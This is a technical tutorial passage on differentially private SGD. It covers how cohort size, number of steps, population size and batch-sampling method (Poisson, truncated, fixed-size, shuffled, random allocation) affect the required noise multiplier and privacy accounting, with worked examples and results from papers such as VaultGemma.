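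A bound of 0.1 on the advantage gives no (ε, δ) guarantee with δ below 0.1, and it allows a true-positive rate of 10.1% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the training runs, the chi-square divergence limited the true-positive rate to at most 0.92% at that false-positive rate. Computing ε separately for the same noise gives a guarantee at a smaller δ, and at the exact σ in these runs, ε was between 0.94 and 1.02 at δ = 0.00001.

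An (ε, δ) target is better when the same people's data will be used in several releases, because their privacy accounting can be combined and most published results use these units. It is also the right target for any mechanism that can fail outright with small probability, for which Kulynych and colleagues advise a δ far below 1/N. A limit on the true-positive rate is easier to explain to the people in the data and adds less unnecessary noise when membership inference is the concern. But someone has to choose the two error rates, and Kulynych and colleagues leave open whether a conventional 5% false-positive rate would satisfy data protection law.

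## Choosing the cohort size and number of steps for a given population

The search for σ used a fixed sampling rate and number of steps, but whoever plans a training run can usually choose both. A larger σ doesn't necessarily make the model worse, because a larger cohort can more than compensate for it.

### The noise in the average gradient

DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by the expected cohort size, qN, so the noise on each coordinate of the average gradient has standard deviation σC/(qN). The average gradient stays about the same size whatever the cohort size, so this standard deviation determines how much the noise disturbs a step. In the running case, with σ = 3.12 and an expected cohort of 600, the standard deviation is 0.0052C.

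In *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict the next word a person types, once with about 100 users per step and once with about 1,250. Both runs used a clipping norm of 15 and noise of standard deviation 0.012 on the average update, so their noise multipliers were 0.08 and 1. The accuracy curves were almost identical, but the first run had no meaningful privacy guarantee, while the second had ε = 1.97 at δ = 10⁻⁹ after 3,000 steps.

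Planning takes less computation with a small-cohort trial, which shows how much noise the average gradient can contain before the model's accuracy becomes unacceptable. A privacy accountant can then compute the cohort size at which that much noise meets the privacy target. If the trial uses private data, its privacy loss also counts toward the total.

The shortcut works as long as the added noise outweighs the randomness that comes from drawing a different cohort at each step. Räisä, Jälkö and Honkela (2024), in *Subsampling is not Magic*, separate the two. Dividing the noisy sum by q gives an estimate of the clipped gradient sum over the whole dataset. On each coordinate, that estimate has variance

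((1 − q)/q) × Σ gᵢ² + (σC/q)²,

where gᵢ is record i's clipped gradient on that coordinate. The first term comes from sampling and the second from the privacy noise. In the running case, the sampling terms add up to at most 5.9 million C² over all coordinates, because no clipped gradient is longer than C. With a million parameters, the noise terms add up to about 97 billion C², some 16,000 times as much. With only 1,000 trainable parameters the factor drops to 16, and sampling noise starts to matter.

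### Larger cohorts with the same number of steps

Suppose the running example keeps its 10,000 steps and its target of ε = 1.26 at δ = 0.00001, and only the sampling rate changes. The table gives the smallest σ that meets this target for 60,000 records, first from the Gaussian formula and then from a numerical accountant.

| q | Cohort | Epochs | σ, Gaussian formula | σ, numerical accountant | σ/q | Noise in the average gradient |
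|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 60 | 10 | 0.635 | 0.70 | 700 | 0.012C |
| 0.01 | 600 | 100 | 3.10 | 3.12 | 312 | 0.0052C |
| 0.1 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 30.2 | 30.3 | 303 | 0.0050C |
| 1 | 60,000 | 10,000 | 302 | 302 | 302 | 0.0050C |

The formula is unreliable in the first row, where training at σ = 0.635 would give a true δ roughly ten times the target at ε = 1.26.

Going from a cohort of 600 to one of 6,000 takes ten times the computation and lowers the noise in the average gradient by only 3%. Going down from 600 to 60 saves 90% of the computation but more than doubles that noise. The Gaussian formula explains both. Solving it for σ/q gives

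σ/q = (√T/μ) × σ√(exp(1/σ²) − 1),

where μ is the Gaussian parameter that corresponds to the target, 0.331 here. The first factor, 302, depends only on the number of steps and the target. The second is the penalty for a small cohort, and it depends only on σ. It is 1.02 at σ = 4, 1.07 at σ = 2, 1.31 at σ = 1 and 3.7 at σ = 0.5. The true penalty at low noise is larger still, about 2.3 at σ = 0.70 where the formula gives 1.8.

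When σ is large, a single participation reveals little. Sampling each record a tenth as often then allows σ to be a tenth as large, but the cohort is also a tenth of the size, so the noise in the average gradient is unchanged. Once σ falls below about 1, an observer has a fair chance of recognising a single participation, so σ can hardly fall any further however rarely each record takes part. Shrinking the cohort further then raises the noise in the average gradient almost in inverse proportion to the cohort size.

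Räisä and colleagues prove the first half of this for Poisson sampling. As the number of steps T goes to infinity, the smallest σ at sampling rate q approaches q times the smallest σ without sampling. They show that σ² must grow at least in proportion to T. Under that much noise, a contribution that is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise becomes indistinguishable from a constant contribution of q, and a constant contribution of q under noise σ is as private as a contribution of 1 under noise σ/q.

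The theorem gives no convergence rate, so they also computed σ/q at finite T with Google's numerical accountant. In every setting they tested, σ/q fell as q rose, most steeply at small q, and it reached its limit sooner when ε was small. For a single step, they reduced the claim that σ/q falls as q rises to an inequality, which they checked numerically but did not prove. They conclude that sampling saves computation but does not improve accuracy.

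Larger values of ε allow less noise, so the penalty for small cohorts begins at a larger cohort size. *POPri* (2025), a paper on federated learning with synthetic data, lists σ for a population of 10,000 clients (user devices). At ε = 1, dividing σ by the sampling rate q gives σ/q = 32 for a cohort of 500, 25 for 1,000 and 19.3 for all 10,000. At ε = 7 the corresponding values are 13.4, 8.2 and 3.35. Going from 500 clients to the full population therefore lowers σ/q by a factor of 1.7 at ε = 1 and 4 at ε = 7.

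When there is enough data and compute, McMahan and colleagues recommend raising q before adding noise or clipping harder, and they suggest a binary search for q instead of σ. This search holds the noise in the average gradient fixed, so σ rises with q. The search can fail if the model tolerates too little noise. In the running example, if the model tolerates noise of at most 0.004C in the average gradient, no cohort size achieves ε = 1.26 over 10,000 steps, because even using the full dataset at every step requires 0.0050C. The remaining options are fewer steps, more records or a larger ε.

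### Larger cohorts with the same number of epochs

Comparing runs at a fixed number of steps favors large cohorts, since the run with 6,000 records per step processes ten times as much data as the run with 600. A fixed computing budget is closer to a fixed number of epochs. In the next table, every run trains for 100 epochs, with the same target and the numerical accountant.

| q | Cohort | Steps T | σ | σ/q | σ/(q√T) |
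|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 60 | 100,000 | 1.17 | 1,170 | 3.70 |
| 0.01 | 600 | 10,000 | 3.12 | 312 | 3.12 |
| 0.1 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 9.64 | 96 | 3.05 |

A tenfold larger cohort now reduces the noise in each average gradient by a factor of more than 3 with no extra computation, but the run has only a tenth as many steps. The last column is proportional to the noise that would remain after averaging the noisy gradients of all T steps. It barely changes, so a run of 1,000 steps has about as much noise overall as a run of 10,000 noisier steps.

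The privacy calculation therefore doesn't determine this choice, which has to depend on how the optimiser behaves. Noisy steps need a small learning rate so that errors average out before the parameters drift. A run with few steps may stop far from the model's best parameters, even if each step has little noise.

Training for longer at a fixed cohort size involves a similar trade-off. Dong and Özgür list σ = 1.22 for 1,000 steps. Training for 10,000 steps raises σ by a factor of 2.6, to 3.12, so each step is noisier, but σ/(q√T) falls from 3.9 to 3.1. This modest gain requires ten times the computation.

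### Scaling laws for private language models

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured the behaviour that the accountant leaves open. They trained BERT-style models, which learn to fill in masked words, with between 4.5 million and 778 million parameters. They varied the noise in the average gradient over 18 levels, always with 1,024 examples per step, and fitted a function that predicts the training loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the noise level. Planning a run then takes no further training:

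1. Fix ε, δ, the number of people N and the computing budget, which is proportional to model size × sequence length × cohort × steps.
2. List the combinations of model size, cohort and steps that use exactly this budget.
3. For each one, find σ with an accountant and divide it by the cohort size.
4. Look up the predicted loss and keep the combination with the lowest.

For the same amount of computation, the best private model is much smaller than the best ordinary one and processes far more tokens (word fragments) per parameter during training. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ under the scaling laws for ordinary training. For ε between 1 and 10, good private configurations process between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual recommendation of 20.

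For a population of 10 million people, McKenna and colleagues compared their configurations with three plausible baselines that used the same amount of computation. The baseline closest to ordinary practice, with 335 million parameters and a batch size of 1,295, performed very badly at most values of ε. Their best configurations needed between a fifth and a hundredth of the computation of such baselines to reach similar loss and privacy. Many combinations of model size, cohort size and number of steps came within 1% of the best loss, so the choice only needs to be roughly right.

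With 100 million people and ε = 1, more computation stops improving the predicted loss at about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues attribute this limit to the accounting, which they examined for runs of 16,000 steps. Repeatedly doubling the cohort, the population or ε alone reduces the noise by less each time, but doubling the cohort together with either of the other two keeps reducing it predictably.

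As a rule of thumb, the returns from a larger cohort start to diminish at a size of roughly N√(ε/T). In the running case this is about 670, which is close to the cohort of 600 and consistent with the first table, where increasing the cohort beyond that size brings almost no further gain.

This method assumes that cohort size affects learning only through the noise in the average gradient. McKenna and colleagues never trained with the large cohorts that the fitted function recommends, and they expect that the method may understate their benefit.

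### VaultGemma

Google then used scaling laws of this kind, refitted with a better treatment of the learning rate, to plan VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it trained privately from the first step. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, give the settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| Expected batch | 517,989 sequences |
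| Steps | 100,000 |
| Guarantee | ε ≤ 2.0 at δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Unit of protection | one sequence of 1,024 tokens |
| Neighbouring relation | zero-out |

The final loss was within 1% of the prediction, which is good evidence that the assumption above holds at a batch size 500 times larger than in the original experiments.

The training data hold 13 trillion tokens, or about 13 billion sequences. With a batch of half a million, each sequence has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of joining a given step and takes part in about four steps on average. Because each sequence takes part so rarely, a σ well below 1 is enough for ε = 2. Dividing by the batch size then reduces the noise in the average gradient to about one millionth of C per coordinate.

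The Gaussian formula also fails in this regime, where it would put ε at about 0.3 for this run. The report instead uses a numerical accountant, with an adjustment for batches that the training code trims or pads to a fixed size.

The ε = 2 guarantee is limited here because it applies to each sequence separately. A long document spans several sequences, and the data mixture can contain the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. In the model's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in only one sequence, but can generally supply one that occurs in many. They would prefer user-level protection wherever the data have a clear owner.

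Private training still lowers quality considerably. VaultGemma answers 11% of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, Google's ordinary model of the same size, and 6% for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. However, when Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues gave VaultGemma 50-token openings from about a million training samples, it never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested did so at a measurable rate.

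### A larger population

A larger population also lowers the sampling rate q, without shrinking the cohort. Ten times as many records cut q tenfold, and because the noisy gradient sum is still divided by the same cohort size, any reduction in σ this allows directly reduces the noise in the averaged gradient.

In the running case, with a cohort of 600, growing the dataset from 6,000 records to 60,000 reduces σ from 30.3 to 3.12, almost a factor of ten. Growing it again to 600,000 reduces σ only to 0.70, a factor of 4.5, because σ is now low enough that a single participation is easy to recognise. The usual rule for δ would also require a smaller δ at that size, and so slightly more noise.

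The values that *POPri* lists for a cohort of 1,000 at ε = 1 show the same slowdown. σ is 19.3 with 1,000 clients in total, 9.9 with 2,000, and 5.2 with 4,000. With 72,000 clients it is 1.14, and nearly doubling the population to 133,000 only lowers it to 1.05. Beyond that point, it is better to use extra clients to enlarge the cohort.

Instead of lowering σ, one can keep it fixed and get a smaller ε. In an early example from 2017, McMahan and colleagues trained a next-word prediction model with protection for everything a user had written. The data were Reddit posts by 763,430 users, with 1,600 tokens from each. With a noise multiplier of 1, an expected cohort of 5,000 users and about 5,000 steps, the moments accountant gave ε = 4.6 at δ = 10⁻⁹. Accuracy was 17.5%, the same as for ordinary training with 100 users per step, but private training needed about 60 times the computation. They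 obtained this accuracy with the shortcut described earlier, training with 100 users per step and the same noise in the average.

They also calculated that the same run on a population of 100 million would have ε = 1.2. This bound is very loose because almost all of it comes from the tail-bound term in the 2016 conversion. A current accountant would give an ε below 0.1.

The population matters even without a benefit from sampling, as in Google's keyboard, Gboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system in which phones upload encrypted training data and protected server hardware does the training. The operator can see which uploads each step uses, so the analysis includes no gain from random sampling and instead uses how often each device takes part and how far apart its turns are.

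For an English model, the system collected 11.8 million uploads and trained for 5,000 steps with 6,500 devices per step. This made 2.75 passes over the uploads, so no device took part more than three times, and each device's turns were at least 1,822 steps apart. In the older system, where phones joined whenever they were available, a device could take part up to eight times, with as few as 561 steps between turns.

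The target was a limit of 0.232 × α on the Rényi divergence at every order α, which corresponds to an ε of about 2.8 at δ = 0.00001. The new system needs σ = 5.16 to meet this target, while the old one would have needed 9.54. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model from the new system had a divergence limit a third as large as the existing model's, and the two performed equally well on typing speed and on how often people changed the suggestions.

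When the privacy accounting counts participations, the required noise jumps each time the schedule forces some device to take part once more, so Daly and colleagues advise stopping just short of a whole number of passes. With 11.8 million uploads and cohorts of 6,500, the third pass ends after about 5,400 steps. For a fixed amount of total work, larger cohorts again improve the ratio of cohort size to σ, but the benefit ends once they no longer increase the learning per step.

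### A floor under the noise multiplier

Since σ can fall so far when participation is rare, one might hope that a large enough dataset would make it negligible. In *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, Ertan and van Dijk prove a limit on this. They consider a single epoch in which training code shuffles the records and splits them into M batches, so that each record takes part in exactly one of M steps. Either

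σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M),

or a membership inference attacker has an advantage of at least about

½ × (1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

With M = 100, either σ is at least 0.33 or the attacker's advantage is at least 0.43. An advantage of 0.43 means the attacker guesses correctly about 72% of the time.

The proof constructs the attack by having the attacker subtract everyone else's gradients. This leaves the same M standard normal values as in the formula for random allocation, with one shifted up by 1/σ if the record is present. The attacker concludes that the record is present if the largest value exceeds 1/σ.

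1. If the record is present, the shifted number exceeds its own mean of 1/σ half the time, so the attack succeeds with probability at least ½.
2. The largest of M standard normal values rarely exceeds √(2 ln M). If 1/σ is at least that large, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1/√(4π ln M).
3. Combining the two gives the stated advantage.

With Poisson sampling, a record has a probability of about 1/e of never being sampled during an epoch, so the guaranteed advantage is multiplied by 1 − 1/e, which reduces it to 0.27 at M = 100. The floor on σ stays the same.

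The floor on σ falls very slowly as the dataset grows. With batches of 256, it is 0.24 for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet and 0.17 for a dataset of 5.8 billion images. The bound therefore rules out worst-case privacy at a σ such as 0.1 for any existing dataset. Training for more epochs doesn't help, since an attacker could ignore the extra ones.

Keeping σ above the floor is far from enough for privacy. Ertan and van Dijk trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, in batches of 128 with σ at the floor of 0.29. An accountant for shuffled batches gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one epoch and above 200 after 25. A σ calibrated to a single-digit ε will already be above the floor. VaultGemma's σ of 0.614 is nearly three times its floor of about 0.22.

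The bound also doesn't show that private models must be inaccurate, although the paper presents it as a limit on privacy and accuracy together. It constrains σ, while accuracy depends on the noise in the average gradient, σC/(qN). With a fixed number of batches per epoch, ten times as many records make each batch ten times as large, so for a given σ this noise falls tenfold, while the lower bound on σ stays the same.

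The paper's experiments fit this reading. After 25 epochs on CIFAR-10 with shuffled batches and σ at the floor, ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, reached the following accuracies.

| Batch | Steps per epoch | σ at the floor | Noise in the average gradient | Accuracy with noise | Accuracy without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 390 | 0.29 | 0.0023C | 43.4% | 82.2% |
| 512 | 97 | 0.33 | 0.00064C | 61.9% | 79.5% |
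| 4,096 | 12 | 0.45 | 0.00011C | 48.3% | 54.5% |

Accuracy rose by 18 points from the first row to the second, although σ was higher, because the average gradient was less noisy. With batches of 4,096, noise lowered accuracy by only 6 points, but training ran for just 300 steps and accuracy was poor even without noise. Ertan and van Dijk tuned the optimiser for noiseless training and kept those settings when they added noise, so tuning for the noise should give smaller accuracy losses than these.

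## Matching the calculation to the way batches are drawn

Nearly every σ so far assumes Poisson sampling, but most training code draws batches differently. In the running example, Poisson sampling needs σ = 3.12 to reach ε = 1.26. If the code shuffles the 60,000 records and takes them 600 at a time, the simplest valid formula gives σ = 30.2 for the same ε. The two runs use the same data, clipping and number of steps, and differ only in the observer's uncertainty about when a record took part.

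### Poisson sampling under three neighbouring relations

The one-dimensional worst case for a sampled step is the same under add-or-remove and zero-out, because a blank record adds nothing to a cohort it joins. The same σ therefore works for both. The two relations differ only for samplers that cap the cohort, whose guarantees depend on the population size N. N can be public under zero-out, but it depends on the protected record under add-or-remove.

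Replace-one neighbours both hold a record in the disputed place, and in the worst case the two gradients point in opposite directions. With C as the unit of length, the observer has to choose between

(1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(1, σ²) and (1 − q)N(0, σ²) + qN(−1, σ²).

For small q, the variance of one step's privacy loss under replace-one is 2q²(e^(1/σ²) − e^(−1/σ²)), compared with q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1) under the other two relations. At high noise the replace-one variance is four times as large, so σ has to roughly double to keep the same ε. The Gaussian approximation gives a σ of about 6.0 for the running case. If σ stays at 3.12, ε is 1.26 under add-or-remove and about 2.6 under replace-one.

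### Poisson sampling with a maximum batch size

The software and chips that train large models work best when every input has the same shape, so cohorts of varying size are awkward to process. The usual solution is to fix a maximum size B, pad smaller cohorts with blank records and discard the excess from larger ones. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024) use this method, called truncated Poisson sampling, and generate the batches with a distributed data-processing system to handle datasets too large to fit in memory.

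Padding doesn't affect privacy, because blank records have zero gradients, but truncation does, because a record that joins a full batch pushes another one out. The simplest way to account for truncation is to set B so high that it almost never happens. If η is the probability that at least one batch in the run exceeds B, and the untruncated run is (ε, δ)-private, then the truncated run is (ε, δ + e^ε η)-private. In the running case, the cohort size has a standard deviation of 24, and B = 770 adds less than 10⁻⁶ to δ. But padding then fills 22% of the places in an average batch, and the hardware still has to process it.

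*Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (Ganesh, 2025) allows a smaller B, provided the code discards records at random. Let s be the number of other records drawn in a step.

1. The proof gives the observer a random ordering of the other records, and s as well if it is below B. If s reaches B, the observer learns only that it did.
2. If s is below B, there is room for the protected record. The step is an ordinary Poisson-sampled Gaussian with noise multiplier σ and rate q.
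3. If s is at least B, the protected record can only get in by taking another's place. The sum then changes by the difference of two clipped gradients, which can be 2C long. This is a Poisson-sampled Gaussian with noise multiplier σ/2, and its rate is q times the average of B/(s + 1) over such cases.
4. The probability of an overflow doesn't depend on the protected record. The accountant can compute the PLD of each case and average the two, weighted by how often each occurs.

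Doubled sensitivity therefore increases the privacy loss only in the steps that overflow. With B = 650, about 2% of the steps in the running case overflow. The Gaussian approximation then gives a σ of about 3.2, about 4% more than without truncation, and padding falls to 8% of each batch. Setting B to the expected size of 600 would raise σ to about 4.9, because half of the steps would overflow.

The probability of an overflow depends on the dataset size N, so under add-or-remove adjacency the guarantee holds only for a dataset of size N and its neighbours with one record fewer. Ganesh advises against using this version when the same data also go into other private releases. Ganesh's zero-out version avoids the problem, although its bound is not quite tight.

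Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2026), in *Counting on Dummies*, remove the doubling. Before truncation, their method adds blank records, called dummies, to each batch. The number of dummies is drawn from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the data, and the method releases the total count of records and dummies. For a given count, if the protected record is missing from the dataset, the batch has one more dummy in its place, so the sum changes by at most C. Because the number of dummies is random, the count reveals little about the record.

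With a million users, a sampling rate of 1/1,000 and 5,000 steps, Poisson sampling needs σ = 0.75 for ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Adding an average of 32 dummy records to each batch of about 1,000 raises ε by less than 1%. For the same share of real records per batch, adding dummies gave a significantly stronger privacy guarantee than Ganesh's analysis gave for plain truncation.

### Batches of a fixed size

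Drawing exactly b of the N records at random for each step gives every record the same chance of being included as Poisson sampling does, q = b/N, but requires roughly twice as much noise.

Suppose b is 600 and every record except the protected one has a clipped gradient of −C along some axis. Without the protected record, the sum is always −600C. If the protected record has a gradient of +C, a batch that contains it has 599 other records, and the sum is −598C. The sum moves by 2C because the protected record replaces another record. Under Poisson sampling, the other records would all stay, and the sum would move by C.

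Ganesh treats this sampler as the extreme case in which truncation always happens. Under add-or-remove adjacency, its privacy is exactly that of Poisson sampling at rate b/N with doubled sensitivity. The running case therefore needs σ = 6.24, which an ordinary PLD accountant can certify when given σ/2 as the noise multiplier.

Replace-one is the more natural relation here because it keeps the number of records fixed, but its worst case is harder to find. Bok compares the Rényi bounds for small q. The bound from Wang and colleagues is close to 2αq²(e^(4/σ²) − 1) at order α. In 2024, Jeremiah Birrell and colleagues reduced it to αq²(e^(4/σ²) − e^(2/σ²)), about a quarter of the earlier bound when the noise is high. Bok's bound has the same leading term as Birrell's and a smaller correction of order q³, so it improves on Birrell's most at high sampling rates.

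Bok's bound can also be tighter than the bounds from accountants that track the whole distribution of the privacy loss, because those accountants need one pair of distributions that covers every threshold e^ε, while a Rényi accountant needs one for a single order. For thresholds above 1, the worst case is a dataset in which the protected record's gradient points away from all the others, paired with a neighbour in which that record is just like the others. For thresholds below 1, it is the same two datasets in reverse order. No real pair of datasets is worst both above and below 1, so an accountant that tracks the whole distribution has to combine the two cases into an artificial pair that is easier to tell apart than any real one, and this loosens its bound at every step.

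Bok shows that three gradients determine the worst case for a Rényi accountant at each order: those of the record, its replacement, and whichever other record would otherwise fill the place. Any two of them are at most 2C apart. At low orders and small q, the worst case is a triangle with sides of length 2C. Three gradients of length at most C cannot form that triangle, so even this bound is somewhat loose.

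Converting moments to ε and δ loosens the bound only once, at the end of the run, while the artificial pair loosens it at every step. A Rényi accountant therefore compares better as the run gets longer. In Bok's comparisons, the whole-distribution accountants sometimes give tighter bounds than the Rényi accountant on short runs and looser bounds on longer ones.

For long runs with small q, the formulas simplify. The whole-distribution accountants behave like a single Gaussian release with

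μ² = 2q²T(e^(4/σ²)Φ(3/σ) + 3Φ(−1/σ) − 2),

while Bok's moments match those of a release with

μ² = 2q²T(e^(4/σ²) − e^(2/σ²)).

At σ = 6.24 in the running case, the values of μ are 0.368 and 0.333. With the conversion loss included, reaching ε = 1.26 requires a σ of about 6.85 with a whole-distribution accountant and about 6.76 with Bok's. These are close, and both are limiting values, so an actual run needs the full calculation. Bok proves that the Rényi bound's advantage grows with ε.

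### Shuffling

Most training code shuffles the records and then takes them in consecutive batches, either reshuffling for each pass or keeping the same order throughout. Reporting the ε computed for Poisson sampling for such a run is common. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) traces this to Abadi and colleagues, who shuffled the data but assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis.

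The reported ε can be far too low. Chua and colleagues consider one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, at δ = 10⁻⁶:

| σ | ε under Poisson sampling | ε under shuffling | ε in a fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.994 | about 10.997 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 | |

At σ = 0.5, the reported guarantee would limit the change in any outcome's probability to a factor of about 7, but the true limit is at least 59,000. Shuffling here adds almost no protection beyond that of a fixed order.

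Shuffling is weaker because the positions of the other records can reveal where the protected one is. Under Poisson sampling, each record joins a batch independently, so knowing where the others are gives no information about the protected one. Under shuffling, a batch that already holds its full number of other records has no room for it. Suppose again that all the other gradients are −C. The batches without the protected record all have the same sum, and the batch with it has a different one. If the noise is low enough for an observer to find that batch, the random order adds no privacy.

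Shuffling gives a smaller δ than Poisson sampling when ε is large enough, because a record takes part exactly once per pass under shuffling but may take part several times under Poisson sampling. Chua and colleagues find, however, that Poisson sampling needs much less noise in several concrete settings.

These results are lower bounds on ε, so they can show that a reported figure is wrong but can't certify a run. Analyzing the run as if the batches came in a fixed order gives a valid upper bound, because shuffling never gives a worse guarantee. With a fixed order, every record takes part once in each of E passes, and the whole run is as private as one Gaussian release with noise multiplier σ/√E. The exact formula for a Gaussian release with μ = √E/σ then gives δ. This bound holds under zero-out, whether or not the code reshuffles between passes.

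For ε = 1.26, the formula gives σ = 3.02 for a single pass over the data and σ = 30.2 for the 100 passes in the running case. At high noise, the σ that shuffling actually requires may be much lower. General upper bounds for shuffling exist, but Chua and colleagues describe them as loose in this setting.

Changing the sampler is easier than accounting for shuffling. *Scalable DP-SGD* extends the lower bounds to several passes and compares models trained with shuffling and with truncated Poisson sampling. At the same σ, the two gave similar accuracy. When each used the σ that its own accounting required, shuffling was worse at small ε, even though the lower bounds favored it. Switching to Poisson sampling therefore loses almost no accuracy and makes the reported ε correct.

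### Random allocation

Shuffling has the advantage of using every record equally often. Random allocation keeps this advantage and avoids the leak. It independently assigns each record to exactly k of the T steps, chosen at random. As under Poisson sampling, batch sizes vary, and the steps assigned to the other records give no information about those assigned to the protected record.

Dong and Özgür explain why this can be more private than Poisson sampling, although it is less random. Let x be the list of zeros and ones that records which steps a record joins, and w the standard normal noise. As σ becomes small, the privacy loss approaches

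‖x‖²/(2σ²) + ⟨x, w⟩/σ + ln P(x),

where P(x) is the probability of that list. Since ‖x‖² is the number of steps that the record joins, any variation in this number has the largest effect on the loss. Under Poisson sampling with an average of three participations, about 1% of records take part eight or more times, and these raise the chance of a high loss. Fixing the count removes the variation. It also makes the list slightly easier to guess, but that affects only the last and smallest term.

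At high noise, the leading term of the loss depends only on the chance of taking part in each step. That chance is k/T for both samplers, so they need nearly the same σ. Dong and Özgür computed σ for more than 60 set-ups from earlier work, and typical results are below. The last column uses their accountant, and the column before it uses an earlier one by Vitaly Feldman and Moshe Shenfeld.

| ε | δ | T | k | σ, Poisson | σ, allocation, Rényi | σ, allocation, earlier PLD | σ, allocation, Monte Carlo |
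|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8.33 × 10⁻⁶ | 176 | 3 | 0.560 | 0.588 | 0.521 | 0.506 |
| 3 | 8.33 × 10⁻⁶ | 176 | 3 | 0.787 | 1.02 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| 8 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 391 | 10 | 0.691 | 0.772 | 0.654 | 0.639 |
| 1.26 | 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 | 10 | 1.22 | 2.09 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| 1.26 | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 100 | 3.12 | 4.42 | 3.23 | 3.12 |
| 1 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 205 | 27.7 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 27.9 |

The saving is largest in the first row, at 9.6%, and zero for the running case in the fifth row. It depends mostly on ε/k, the budget per participation, so random allocation is worth considering when each record is used only a few times and ε is fairly large. Dong and Özgür rely on earlier experiments in which the two samplers gave the same accuracy at the same noise; they did not train any models themselves.

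The choice of accountant matters more than the choice of sampler. Random allocation looks worse than Poisson sampling in every row under the Rényi bound, and 20% worse in the last row under the earlier PLD accountant.

The exact calculation is hard because the observer has to consider every possible set of steps. With 10,000 steps and 100 participations, there are about 10²⁴² such sets. Dong and Özgür estimate δ by simulation instead.

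1. Draw a random list of outputs y₁, …, y_T as they would occur with the record in the dataset, and give step i the weight wᵢ = exp((2yᵢ − 1)/(2σ²)).
2. The likelihood ratio is the average, over all sets of k steps, of the product of their weights. A recursion computes it without listing the sets. Let F(t, r) be the sum of these products over all ways of placing r participations in steps t to T. Either step t is not among them or it is, so F(t, r) = F(t + 1, r) + wₜF(t + 1, r − 1). This takes about T × k operations, or a million in the running case.
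3. Most draws don't need the recursion. The log of the ratio is never more than k times the log of the average weight. If this bound is at most ε, the draw contributes nothing to δ, and the program moves on. Only a fraction of about δ of the draws passes this test.
4. Average max(0, 1 − e^(ε − L)) over all the draws to estimate δ.

An average of random draws does not prove that σ is large enough, so to certify σ the method adds a statistical test and counts the test's chance of error toward δ. This is why the certified σ in the last row is slightly above the Poisson value, and more draws would close the gap. The number of draws grows roughly as ln(1/δ)/δ, which is over a million for the running case. Finding σ took 12 minutes to 12 hours per set-up on 16 to 32 processor cores, and most runs finished in under four hours. That is little computation compared with training a large model, but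 it is inconvenient for comparing many plans.

*Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) makes the numerical alternative much faster. When a record takes part in one of t steps, the likelihood ratio is the average of t independent ratios, one per step. The accountant therefore has to add the ratios themselves, whereas ordinary composition adds their logarithms. The ratios can range over many orders of magnitude, so an evenly spaced grid fine enough for the small ones would need impractically many points to cover the large ones.

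Their grid has the same number of points between 1 and 2, between 2 and 4, between 4 and 8, and so on. When adding a large ratio and a small one, the program can round the small one to the large one's coarser spacing without changing the rounded result. Each range then needs only a few short Fourier transforms. The program finds the distribution of the sum by repeated doubling, so a thousand steps take fewer than 20 rounds. In their tests, the new accountant took at most 0.03 seconds to reach the same accuracy as the earlier one, which needed about 1,000 seconds on one processor core.

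For k participations, the accountant divides the run into k blocks, computes the distribution for one random step per block, and composes the blocks. The result is also a valid bound when the k steps can fall anywhere in the run. Dong and Özgür attribute the excess noise of the earlier PLD accountant in their table to this reduction, but rounding may contribute as much in the running case. The Gaussian estimate for one step per epoch is 3.10, the same as for Poisson sampling, so an exact calculation should give a value well below 3.23. The new accountant uses the rounding method from *Connect the Dots*, which removes most of the rounding error.

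Unlike a simulation, this method produces a full PLD, which an analyst can compose with the privacy loss of other releases. It is the practical choice for planning and for runs that use one random step per epoch. The simulation is worthwhile for a final run at low noise, where it can still save a few per cent. If the hardware needs batches of a fixed size, the dummies described above also work for random allocation, and Feldman and colleagues know of no other analysis that covers truncation in that setting.

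### Training without random sampling

All of these savings require that the batches are drawn at random and that the observer can't see the draw. Neither is certain when the training data stay on people's phones. A phone might take part only when it is available, and the server that adds up the contributions can count them.

If the phones do toss their own coins and only the count is visible, dummy messages solve the problem. Each phone sends a random number of blank messages that look the same as real ones, so the server sees a noisy count. Feldman and colleagues also analyse a version in which only the phones that join a batch send dummies, so the other phones send nothing. For large batches, its ε is practically the same.

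If participation isn't random, the calculation must allow for an observer who knows exactly when each person took part. With independent noise at every step, a run in which nobody takes part more than k times is as private as one Gaussian release with noise multiplier σ/√k. For 100 participations, σ must be 30.2, the same as for a fixed order.

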